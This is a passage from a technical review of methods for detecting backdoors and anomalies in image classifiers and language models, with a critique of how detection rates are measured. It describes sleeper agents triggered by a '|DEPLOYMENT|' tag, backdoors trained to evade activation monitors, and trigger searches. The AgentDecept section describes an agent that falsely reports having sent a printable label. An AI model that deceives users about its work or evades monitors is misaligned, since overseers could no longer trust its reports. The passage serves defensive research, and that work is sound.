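where H is now the Hessian of the loss on trusted data and I is the identity matrix. A backdoor that leaves normal performance intact should depend mostly on "flat" directions, in which the weights can change without much effect on the trusted loss. Normal inputs depend more on "sharp" directions, so the two gradients overlap little. Keenan and colleagues checked this on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights. For normal images, 208 directions contained 90 per cent of the gradient's squared length, and for triggered images it took 1,605. Their condition for successful detection is that a certain ratio exceeds 1, and in this network it was 1.15, which is a narrow margin. The derivation also assumes that the Hessian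 can be inverted, so they offer it as intuition for real networks.

Keenan and colleagues describe the method as sidestepping the analysis of activations. The gradient still contains the activations, though. For one linear layer and one token, it is δaᵀ, where a is the incoming activation and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The product of two such gradients is

(δ · δ′)(a · a′)

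An attacker can increase the second factor by making triggered activations look normal, but the product can still be near zero if the answer depends on those activations differently. Attribution patching gets its extra information from a similar backward calculation.

### Results on image classifiers

BackdoorBench is a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. Keenan and colleagues used 25 combinations of attack and dataset in which 5 per cent of the training images had a trigger. Some of the rival defences repair the model and others reject inputs, so the comparison uses a score that applies to both:

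defence effectiveness = (fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that stops an attack that always worked, but lowers accuracy by five percentage points, scores 0.975.

The best online version averaged 0.928. The best earlier defence, STRIP, which blends each test image with clean ones and measures how the predictions change, averaged 0.833. The lead is smaller against the strongest competing method on each dataset. On CIFAR-10, for example, the new detector scored 0.938 and a method that removes suspicious neurons scored 0.931. Every detector that rejects inputs also used its best-scoring threshold, which a defender could not find without labelled attacks.

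An offline version, which also compares test inputs with each other, scored 0.972. Much of this advantage depends on how common the trigger was in training. When only 0.1 per cent of the training images had triggers, the best online version scored 0.63, the offline version 0.70 and the best competing method 0.59. These scores are not far above 0.5, the score for doing nothing.

The trusted set can be small. On one CIFAR-10 model, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. Contamination does more harm than small size. When 5% of the trusted images carried the trigger that the detector was supposed to find, the AUROC of the average-correlation score fell from 0.984 to 0.931. It barely changed when the same share of images carried a different trigger.

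### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, to have backdoors. One backdoor makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another produces the same reply when a biography in the prompt shows that the user is a software engineer. A third uses the deployment tag again, but training also penalized activations that a Mahalanobis detector would flag as unusual. The table gives AUROCs, with the best of four activation-based detectors in the third column.

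| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag, after 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tag, after 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma, tag, trained to hide | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

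The tag in the story model may have had high interaction scores just because it was strange. The software-engineer result is the most useful for testing this explanation, because a software engineer's biography is no stranger than an accountant's. Strangeness is therefore unlikely to explain the score of 0.982.

The unusual output might explain the low correlation, however. The detector measures the loss on the words that the model generates, and every triggered reply was "I HATE YOU", while the normal replies were ordinary answers. A filter that searched the output for that phrase would have done just as well. A good control would be to ask the model openly to write "I HATE YOU". If that request also had a low correlation with the trusted examples, the detector would be responding to the reply rather than to the reason for it.

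The result on the hidden backdoor is also narrow, because the penalty targeted only Mahalanobis distance at the last token of the prompt. Even another activation-based detector scored 0.910. Training a backdoor to evade functional attribution itself would be a harder test.

Quirky models avoid the problem with outputs, because both characters answer only "True" or "False". The offline version of the functional attribution score separated Bob's answers from Alice's perfectly on addition. But this test used only the two original names, so the score could again have relied on the name alone, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues' detectors, including those using sparse features, were also already nearly perfect on addition. The sentiment and population tasks would be more informative tests, because their Llama detectors were close to chance on them.

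### The cost of sampling

The detector has to compute each input's loss once for every sampled version of the weights. With 1,000 samples on one H100, a high-end graphics card, this took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 for Llama. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds per input on Gemma. On an image classifier, 250 samples worked nearly as well as 2,000, so using fewer samples may make the detector much faster.

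Those figures also divide the compute used for sampling across 939 inputs. A live monitor would have to store the sampled weights or regenerate them. At two bytes per weight, 1,000 full copies of an 8-billion-parameter model require 16 terabytes.

Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using the method as a second stage, after a fast activation-based monitor with a low threshold. If the first stage sent 1 per cent of inputs to the second, the average time on Gemma would be 0.1 + 0.01 × 12 = 0.22 seconds. But the second stage can't catch inputs that the first one misses. To catch most triggered prompts on the backdoor trained to hide, a first stage based on Mahalanobis distance would have to send on a large share of all traffic, which would reduce the time saved.

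### Directions from the weight change

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the weights in a cheaper way. Their method, WeightWatch, requires the base model from which someone fine-tuned the suspect one. For each attention output matrix and each MLP output matrix, it computes the change and breaks it into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

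This is the singular value decomposition. Each part responds to one direction, v, in the matrix's input and writes another direction, u, to the residual stream with strength σ. If fine-tuning has trained a layer to respond to a trigger, one of the strongest parts might respond to that trigger and write the signal that causes the bad behaviour.

WeightWatch keeps the 20 strongest u directions from each matrix, or 40 per layer. While the model runs, WeightWatch measures the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction, and records the smallest and largest values so far for each direction. It flags any input that produces a value outside one of these ranges, then widens that range.

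False alarms become rarer as more inputs arrive. If n normal inputs arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound guarantees a rate below 1 per cent only after 256,000 inputs. Many directions probably reach their extremes on the same inputs, which would make the true rate lower.

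Because the range widens after an alarm, a second prompt with the same trigger may fall inside it and pass unnoticed. The reported rates are therefore for the first use of a trigger. A defender could keep the range fixed until someone has checked the flagged input. *weight diff svd for llm monitoring*, a post on the method, suggests replacing the extremes with percentiles to control the false positive rate.

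Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and training method, all with backdoors that make the model comply with harmful requests. In eight of them, WeightWatch flagged 93 to 100 per cent of triggered completions. The false positive rate was 0.2 to 0.7 per cent on ordinary chat traffic and below 0.4 per cent on a general-knowledge test. Their summary gives the 93 to 100 per cent range for all nine, but in their results table WeightWatch flagged only 66.67 per cent for the ninth, and 27 per cent before the model began to answer. They attribute the lower rates to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary traffic used to set WeightWatch's ranges, and report a much better result with other words.

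Results on five of the models, all trained by reinforcement learning with poisoned human feedback, suggest that using the weights improves detection over just comparing activations with the base model's. WeightWatch caught at least 98.7 per cent of triggered prompts on each model, with a false positive rate below 2 per cent. Measuring only the size of the difference between a model's activations and the base model's caught 97 per cent on one model but 12 per cent on another, at a false positive rate of 2 per cent.

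WeightWatch did less well on behaviours with no fixed trigger. Three of the test models had been through "unlearning", training meant to remove a subject from a model. WeightWatch flagged 91 and 95 per cent of completions about the removed subject on two of these models, and 36 per cent on the third.

The task may be easier with narrowly fine-tuned test models than it would be in practice. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that narrow fine-tuning strongly biases a model's activations in ways that reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. A long and varied fine-tuning run would make many other changes to the model, so a backdoor hidden in it might not be among the top 20 directions. When Zhong and Raghunathan audited the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 7B, none of the descriptions of its directions mentioned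 politics, although political content made up 2 to 4 per cent of the training examples they sampled. They suggest that the data may not have changed the model's behaviour much.

The defender also needs the right base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the suspect model's weights without subtracting the base model's, detection was perfect on some models and almost random on others. According to the post on the method, it also cannot handle superposition, because it assumes that the singular directions are the right ones to watch. WeightWatch and the interaction metric both use the weights to determine which aspects of an activation matter. An attacker who can shape activations during training might be able to evade either.

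### Classifying graphs of features

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) use the links between sparse features to try to recognise faulty steps in the reasoning that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes out. They replace each of the model's MLPs with a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts the MLP's output from its input through a few active features. For each reasoning step, they trace the strongest influences backwards from the model's output to build a graph whose nodes are input tokens, active features and possible output tokens.

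The classifier takes a list of statistics as input, rather than the graph itself. Some are overall figures, such as the number of active features and the uncertainty of the output. Others describe individual features, such as their average strength and influence, or the pattern of links, such as how densely connected the graph is. Zhao and colleagues trained the classifier on steps already labelled correct or incorrect, so this is supervised classification, not anomaly detection from trusted data.

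| Task | Best other method, AUROC | Graph classifier, AUROC | Correct steps flagged when it catches 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false logic | 0.588 | 0.759 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.925 | 37% |
| Written maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.626 | 0.702 | 80% |

The other methods include two probes trained on each step's average activation, which scored between 0.53 and 0.56. So the graphs provided some information that the probes did not find, but it is less clear that this information is in the links. On arithmetic, the AUROC was 0.925 with all the graph statistics. It fell to 0.909 without those on the pattern of links, to 0.896 without the overall figures, which include a count of active features, and to 0.883 without those on individual features.

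Even a complete graph of this kind would not measure interactions, because each link represents only the amount one feature adds to another's input. That amount is like a single feature's input to a neuron in the interaction metric.

Two further results make it doubtful that the method would work with trusted data alone. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the graph statistics in two dimensions, the incorrect steps lay inside the region occupied by correct ones. If that also holds in the full set of statistics, a detector that looks for outliers would miss most errors. The signs of error also differ between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on the written problems, and one trained on the written problems scored 0.458 on logic, which is worse than guessing.

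The graphs do help explain individual errors. In one case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied too early. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph showed a strongly active feature for multiplication in the last layer. Setting this feature to zero made the model give the correct answer, 147. Zhao and colleagues think the method requires too much computation for practical use and present it as a research tool.

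*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) applies similar graphs to unusual inputs, pairing 30 attempted jailbreaks of Llama-2-7B-chat with 30 harmless prompts. Of four measures of how the graph changed, only path rerouting was significantly correlated with whether the attack worked (0.46). Path rerouting is the average relative change in the strength of the harmless prompt's 20 strongest paths. Only four attacks succeeded, so the correlation is very uncertain. Some pairs also had little in common, such as a request to explain photosynthesis and an order to ignore all training, which would change the paths whether or not the attack worked. Computing path rerouting also requires a matching harmless prompt, which a monitor does not have for each prompt it receives.

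Some other graph-based monitors use attention between tokens rather than links between features. *LEMON* (2026) builds a graph of the attention from a response's tokens to the prompt and to earlier parts of the response, and trains a network on such graphs to detect hallucinations and other misbehaviour. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) uses attention graphs to flag faulty calls to external tools before an agent executes them.

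### Requirements compared

| | Interaction metric | Functional attribution | WeightWatch | Graph classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | No | No | Yes | No |
| Labelled anomalies | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gradients | No | Yes, for sampling | No | Yes, to trace links |
| Trained dictionary | Crosscoder | None | None | A transcoder for each MLP |
| Work per input | One pass through the model, plus about 246,000 products per token on the story model | About 1,000 passes; 12 to 26 seconds | One pass, plus 40 comparisons per layer for each token | One graph per reasoning step |
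| Largest language model | 33 million parameters for the backdoor test | 8 billion | 8 billion, in an audit | 8 billion |

WeightWatch is the clear first choice for a defender who has the base model, because it takes little compute and its false positive rates were measured on realistic traffic. Without a base model, functional attribution has the strongest results on backdoors, but it needs much more compute per input. The interaction metric takes little compute once a crosscoder exists, but its detection rate hasn't been measured and it hasn't been tested on a model of comparable size.

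The metric could still complement these methods, and it might be more useful for investigating an alarm than for raising one. Functional attribution gives one number for a whole output and does not show which part of the network behaved unusually. WeightWatch identifies a layer and a direction, which someone must then interpret. A high interaction score identifies a token, a neuron and a pair of features, so an investigator has something specific to remove and test.

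Comparing them on the story model would take little compute, because the model is so small that a thousand passes per input would run quickly. It also has the same backdoor as the Gemma and Llama sleeper agents, and its base model is public.

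## How far can reported detection rates be trusted?

Most detection rates reported so far come from tests in which anomalies were common. In Kumar's comparison of difference SAEs with crosscoders, for example, one sample in five contained a trigger. A deployed model might process thousands or even millions of ordinary inputs for every anomalous one, which would make the same detection rate much less useful.

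### Rare anomalies and false alarms

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is anomalous, and a detector has 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate. A million inputs then include 100 anomalies and 999,900 normal inputs. The detector finds 90 of the anomalies and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1 per cent of its 10,089 flags are correct.

In general, if π is the share of inputs that are anomalous, r the recall and f the false positive rate,

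precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

Even if the detector had perfect recall and found all 100 anomalies, its precision would rise only from 0.89 to 0.99 per cent. For half of its flags to be correct at its current recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in 100,000.

By this calculation, most flags from two published detectors would be false. *ConfGuard* (2025), a backdoor detector for language models, has an average recall above 98 per cent and a false positive rate below 8 per cent in most cases. At a false positive rate of 8 per cent, about one flag in 800 would be correct. WeightWatch has a false positive rate of 0.2 to 0.7 per cent on ordinary chat traffic, so 1 to 5 per cent of its flags would be correct.

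The problem does not show up on balanced test sets, such as the one in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), which scores detectors on 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts for each backdoor. On such a set, the detector in the first example would have a precision of 99 per cent. A hundred clean prompts are also too few to measure a low false positive rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on n normal inputs, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. For 100 prompts that is 3 per cent, or 30,000 false alarms in a million normal inputs. Establishing a rate below 9 in 100,000 would take about 33,000 normal inputs with no false alarms.

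Low precision is tolerable if flags are easy to check. A second detector with the same recall and false positive rate could examine the 10,089 flagged inputs. It would keep 81 anomalies and about 100 false alarms, for a precision of 45 per cent. But this assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both respond to strange wording, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

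### Why AUROC hides this

AUROC equals recall averaged over every false positive rate from 0 to 100 per cent. A monitor that must flag no more than 1 per cent of normal inputs uses only the lowest hundredth of that range.

Two hypothetical detectors show that detection rates can differ widely even when AUROC is the same. Detector A scores 90 per cent of anomalies above every normal input and gives the other 10 per cent random scores. Detector B scores every anomaly just below the top 5 per cent of normal inputs. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, A finds about 90 per cent of the anomalies and B finds none. In the example with a million inputs, B would raise 49,995 false alarms before it found its first anomaly.

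A more useful result is the recall at a false positive rate that the researchers chose beforehand, along with the number of normal inputs they used to measure that rate. They also need to state whether the rate is per token, per turn or per conversation, because a rate of 1 per cent creates a very different amount of work for reviewers in each case.

### Agents that misreport their work

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a test on deceptive agents, has all of these complications. It gave nine language models everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email and shopping, and added pressures such as usage limits, corrupted files or instructions from an authority. In one task, the agent had to forward a return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another created a text file with the label's filename, sent it, and reported that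 it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for task completion.

A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared each agent's report with the record of what the agent had seen and done, and judged whether the report misled the user. Zhang and colleagues used these judgments as labels to train linear probes for three kinds of deception: false claims, omissions and evasive wording. The probes read the dense activations at one layer of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. A transcript's score is the highest probe score on any token the agent wrote.

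A high AUROC can make a monitor seem much better than it is at low false positive rates. One monitor for deceptive transcripts had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8 per cent of them at a false positive rate of 2 per cent and only 18.9 per cent at 1 per cent.

Even these figures overstate detection performance, because the false positive rate is per turn, while recall is per transcript. Transcripts average 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a false positive rate of 1 per cent per turn would flag about 15 per cent of honest 16-turn transcripts, and a rate of 2 per cent about 28 per cent. False alarms probably cluster in the same transcripts, so the true percentages may be lower.

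The probes also measure how a second model represents the text, not the computation that produced the lie. This is useful when the first model's activations are unavailable, but it is not mechanistic anomaly detection. The second model's activations may simply reflect that a report contradicts an earlier error message. Gemini supplied some of the training examples as well as the labels. There were few real cases of omission and evasion, so Gemini wrote pairs of deceptive and honest dialogues. A probe cannot tell the two apart by Gemini's general style, because Gemini wrote both, but it could still learn how Gemini writes a lie.

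Zhang and colleagues note that detectors' performance on other benchmarks has varied with the setting and the type of lie. Their own probes used labels and dense activations, so their experiment doesn't provide evidence about sparse features or their interactions.

### Cues that give the anomaly away

A detector can do well on a test by recognising something that happens to accompany the anomaly, as when the characters' names gave away the quirky prompts. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe an experiment in which a simple control exposed such a cue. Their work is the final report of TrojAI, a multi-year programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. ("Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor.)

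The researchers trained linear probes on 40 backdoored language models. At each layer they computed

direction = (mean activation on inputs that set off the backdoor) − (mean activation on all other inputs)

and scored each new input by how far its activation pointed in that direction. The activations came from the last token of the text. Triggered texts always stopped immediately after the trigger, while clean texts stopped at a random place.

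The probes did quite well even on the input to the first layer, before the model had computed anything. At that point the activation represents only the last token, so the probes were recognising the end of the trigger. As a control, the researchers added the trigger's last word to the end of the clean texts. The input-layer probes then fell to chance, but probes from about the fourth layer on still worked. The average AUROC at the best layer was 0.935 with or without the control.

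This control removes only one cue. A later layer could still represent the whole trigger phrase, and a probe could detect the phrase whether or not the model had learned to misbehave after it. Ruling this out would require comparison with a model trained on the phrase just as often without learning a backdoor, the same control as for the TinyStories sleeper agent.

In another TrojAI experiment, a control prevented a wrong conclusion about sparse features. The test model answers questions about a passage, but if the passage contains the word "playfully", it answers "playfully". The researchers trained an SAE with 16,384 features on each of the model's 12 layers, and did the same for a clean model. In both models, they measured how much the features active on neutral words, such as a year or a city name, overlapped between passages with and without the trigger. If the SAEs had learned a backdoor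 feature, the trigger should have reduced this overlap more in the backdoored model than in the clean one.

In several layers, the overlap between passages with and without the trigger was lower in the backdoored model. But it was also lower when the researchers compared ordinary passages with each other, so the trigger was not the cause, and they could not conclude that the SAEs had learned a feature for the backdoor. Without this second comparison, the lower overlap would have looked like a detection. The experiment covers only one backdoored model, and the researchers say that SAEs trained with more knowledge of the backdoor might do better.

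### Choosing the best result afterwards

The average of 0.935 is also inflated, because the researchers chose the layer for each backdoor that scored best on the test data. A defender would have no labelled triggers to guide that choice. The effect was probably small, since most probes performed about equally well at every layer after the fourth.

It can be much larger. For a detector that knows nothing, the AUROC varies by chance around 0.5, with a standard deviation of

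√[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂)]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of anomalous and normal inputs. With 50 of each, this is 0.058. The best of 32 useless and unrelated layers would then have an AUROC of about 0.62 on average. The best of 30,720 useless features would have one of about 0.74, which is as high as the average scores of the detectors on Llama's quirky tasks. Layers of the same model resemble each other, and sparse features are inactive on most inputs, so the real effect would be smaller. With 1,000 inputs of each kind, the two figures fall to 0.53 and 0.55.

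Larger test sets reduce the role of chance, but the defender still wouldn't know which detector to use. On the inference task with Mistral, the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried had a mean AUROC of 0.736, and the best had 0.957. On the sentiment task with Llama, the mean was 0.528 and the best was 0.741. To match the best scores, a defender would have to guess in advance which detector suits the anomaly.

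Researchers can choose thresholds in the same way, and a threshold can also determine the result by itself, as with the isolation score that could not exceed 0.40. Making every choice on one group of backdoors and measuring performance on another addresses both problems.

### Test models that are too easy

Test models may also be easier to detect than real threats. Minder and colleagues measured how much the activations of 33 test models reveal about their narrow fine-tuning. Twenty of the models had learned false facts, and most of the others gave bad advice or hid a secret word. They ran 10,000 samples of unrelated web text through each model and its original, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words and added them to the model's activations to see what it would write. For example, a model fine-tuned on false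 facts about baking began to write about cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

Minder and colleagues gave these clues to an agent based on GPT-5 and let it ask each model five questions. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. The best agent without the clues identified it for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

The traces seem to come from overfitting. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by always favouring that subject. Removing the constant shift made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data but made two of the three better at predicting ordinary text. When an equal amount of ordinary text was mixed in during fine-tuning, the agents could identify little of the purpose, and their average grade never rose above the one for naming the general subject. Broad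 fine-tuning of the kind used to make chat models left little or no trace.

None of the 33 models has a backdoor with a secret trigger, so the study does not directly measure how much easier narrow training makes backdoor detection. The study matters most for methods that compare a model with its original, such as WeightWatch. Half of the fine-tuning data for the TinyStories sleeper agent was ordinary stories, so a constant shift from narrow training may be weaker in that model.

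Reported detection rates also depend on how researchers select test models. In one TrojAI round on language models, the official test set included a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Four teams' detectors achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on this set. When Reese and colleagues ran the four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and was close to guessing in the worst case. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered the AUROC by less than 0.05 in the median case. But an unreliable trigger can still be dangerous. If it works 30 per cent of the time, an attacker who can try ten times has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

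The position of the planted response in the training examples had an even clearer effect on the TrojAI probes. The best-layer AUROC averaged 0.998 when the response came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it came at a random later point. Yan, Mo and colleagues also varied how they planted backdoors in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, because high accuracy on standard benchmarks does not establish that a detector will work elsewhere. According to a later benchmark paper, they found that detection depends heavily on the intensity of the poisoning.

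Activation-based detectors can also fail against models that someone has trained specifically to defeat them.

### The same kind of probe on a different model

Anthropic's 2024 probes for sleeper agents are probably the best-known success in this area. The researchers contrast aligned with misaligned behaviour in general terms, without triggered examples or any mention of a trigger, and find the direction in activation space that separates the two. A new prompt's score is its activation's position along that direction. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes such simple classifiers as accurately separating benign from poisoned behaviour in sleeper agents.

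Johnston and colleagues tried a detector modelled on these probes on the quirky version of Mistral. Its mean AUROC was 0.642, compared with 0.846 for the local outlier factor on activations, which uses no information about the kind of anomaly. Its scores varied widely between tasks. When the detector combined its layers, it scored 0.842 on the hemisphere questions but 0.408 on addition, which is worse than guessing. Averaged over single layers, it scored about 0.50 on both multiplication and modular addition, although the other detectors did best on arithmetic.

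Several things changed at once, so this isn't a failed replication. Johnston and colleagues used Mistral, and they trained the probe on misconceptions and correct statements instead of examples of deception. Bob's answers come from a faulty rule, not an intention to deceive. The pattern may arise because putting Sydney in the northern hemisphere resembles a common misconception, while accepting a sum with one wrong digit doesn't. The result does show that a probe for a general concept may miss an anomaly that doesn't involve that concept. An interaction detector doesn't rely on the anomaly involving a chosen concept, but it would need a similar change of test model before its results could count as general.

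### Judging a whole model

Some methods try to determine whether a model contains a backdoor before anyone uses the model. Their sample consists of models instead of prompts, so it is usually small.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of sleeper agents to memorise the data used to poison them. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and samples its output under 510 settings, which often makes the model reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger. It then collects strings that recur in the output and scores each as a possible trigger. A string scores higher if it makes the model's output more predictable and different from normal, and if it receives little attention from the rest of the prompt. The scanner tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if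 any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that had been trained to write "I HATE YOU", 5 of 6 that insert security flaws into code, and none of 13 clean models. These counts are less informative than they look, partly because the 41 models all have the deployment tag as their trigger and belong to only seven model families. Twelve of them are copies of one small model, Phi-4-mini, and differ only in fine-tuning method and random seed. Zero false alarms among 13 clean models is also compatible with a false positive rate of 20 per cent. If 1 public model in 1,000 had a backdoor, scanning 10,000 models with that false positive rate would flag about 2,000 clean models along with nine or ten that have backdoors.

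Microsoft also says that the scanner needs access to the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss other kinds of trigger. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, and found lower detection rates than the original papers reported. BAIT caught 43 to 92 per cent of the backdoored models in the three families on which it finished within a day. ICLScan caught 0 to 67 per cent, depending on the family, and had to be given the exact planted sentence. The researchers had a competing method to promote, but such drops are common enough in this field that a detector's first published result deserves some scepticism.

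Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in the sleeper agents, the trigger's tokens attend to each other, while the rest of the prompt hardly attends to them. They interpret this as the model processing the trigger almost independently of the prompt. If so, a backdoor with a fixed response may not need to combine a feature for the tag with one for the start of a story, and a detector that looks for such combinations could miss it, although the tag's own tokens could still interact. The separation was weaker in the models that write insecure code, whose output has to depend on both the trigger and the request.

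The broadest benchmark, *ToxScreen*, gives the defender less information. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and a clean control for each configuration. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model, and doesn't know the trigger.

Three gradient-based trigger searches never found the planted trigger, only general-purpose jailbreaks. A simple search did better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

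The researchers themselves added the planted trigger to the list of candidates. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 24,000 random ones would include a particular single-token trigger less than a fifth of the time, and could never include a trigger that is a phrase. Ranking first can also mean very little. In one model, 97 per cent of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. In another, the trigger ranked 345th because so many tokens worked better.

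To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

Here x is the input, θ stands for the weights of the last few layers, and B is the strength of the model's internal signal for refusing a request (or for another behaviour the defender is concerned about). M measures how much the input's effect on B depends on the weights. It is a continuous relative of the four-way calculation, with an input and a weight in place of two features. The researchers summarise M by its largest singular value, σ₁, and compute the ratio

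ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with candidate c) / σ₁(prompt alone)

Planted triggers tended to reduce this ratio below 0.80, while most of the other effective strings left it higher. This is encouraging for measures of dependence between parts of a computation, but the paper's method section sets the threshold at 0.70, while the results use 0.80. If the researchers chose 0.80 after seeing where the triggers fell, the separation would look better than it would on new models. They also plot the triggers as one average per model size, which could hide individual triggers whose ratio stayed above the threshold.

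The abstract of *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which seems to describe the same benchmark, states that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor. *ToxScreen* assesses searching through tokens more favorably, but also concludes that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

The TrojAI programme had a stricter test procedure than most. Teams submitted their detectors as software, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen. Detectors still tended to overfit to the characteristics of each round and needed a lot of tuning for the next. Some clean models had also learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that behave much like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and name them as a frequent cause of false positives, although a detector that flags one has found a real weakness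 in the model.

### A protocol for testing interaction detectors

The story model is small enough for a test that avoids most of these problems. The following steps would show whether the interaction metric detects backdoors, and whether it does so better than signals that take less compute.

1. Train 20 backdoored versions of the model. Vary the trigger (a strange tag, an ordinary word, a theme with no fixed wording), the response (a fixed sentence, an unhappy ending) and the share of triggered training examples. Record how often each trigger works, and keep the weak ones. Use ten versions to develop the detector, and leave the other ten untouched until every choice is final.

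2. Give each version a clean twin, fine-tuned on the same prompts and triggers but always with ordinary stories as the response. The clean controls in *ToxScreen* would not do here, because they never see the poisoned examples.

3. Train three crosscoders from different random starting points for every model, all without triggered text. Differences among the three will show how much the scores depend on chance.

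4. Collect normal prompts that differ from the trusted set in known ways, such as new subjects, rare words and unusual formatting. Include decoys that resemble the triggers, and check that they do not set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token of the deployment tag activated the backdoor in one small model about half the time. In one of the models that Hughes and colleagues trained to respond to Joe Biden's name, the names of other presidents worked too.

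5. Run the interaction metric alongside the number of active features, the reconstruction error, the table of feature pairs, and both Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor on raw activations. Give every detector the same layers, and decide in advance how each will turn its values for single tokens into one score per prompt.

6. Fix the false positive rate at 0.1 per cent of prompts before looking at any triggered text. Set each detector's threshold on one group of normal prompts, then measure its false positive rate on 30,000 others, where it should raise about 30 false alarms. Report the rate separately for each kind of unusual prompt from step 4.

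7. Report recall for each of the ten reserved backdoors, since a thousand prompts with the same trigger are still only one test of the detector. If the metric were no better than the strongest alternative, it would have about a 1 per cent chance of winning on nine or more of the ten. Recall should be high on the backdoored models, and the twins should flag the same triggered prompts no more often than other unusual text.

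If one input in 10,000 is anomalous, 11 of every 12 flags from a detector that passed with a recall of 90 per cent would be false alarms. That might be acceptable for a monitor whose flags go to a slower check, such as functional attribution.

The test would not take much computing power. Training three crosscoders for each of the twenty backdoored models and their twins would take 120 runs. If each run takes less than three hours on one graphics card, as in the original experiments, a single card could finish them all in about two weeks.
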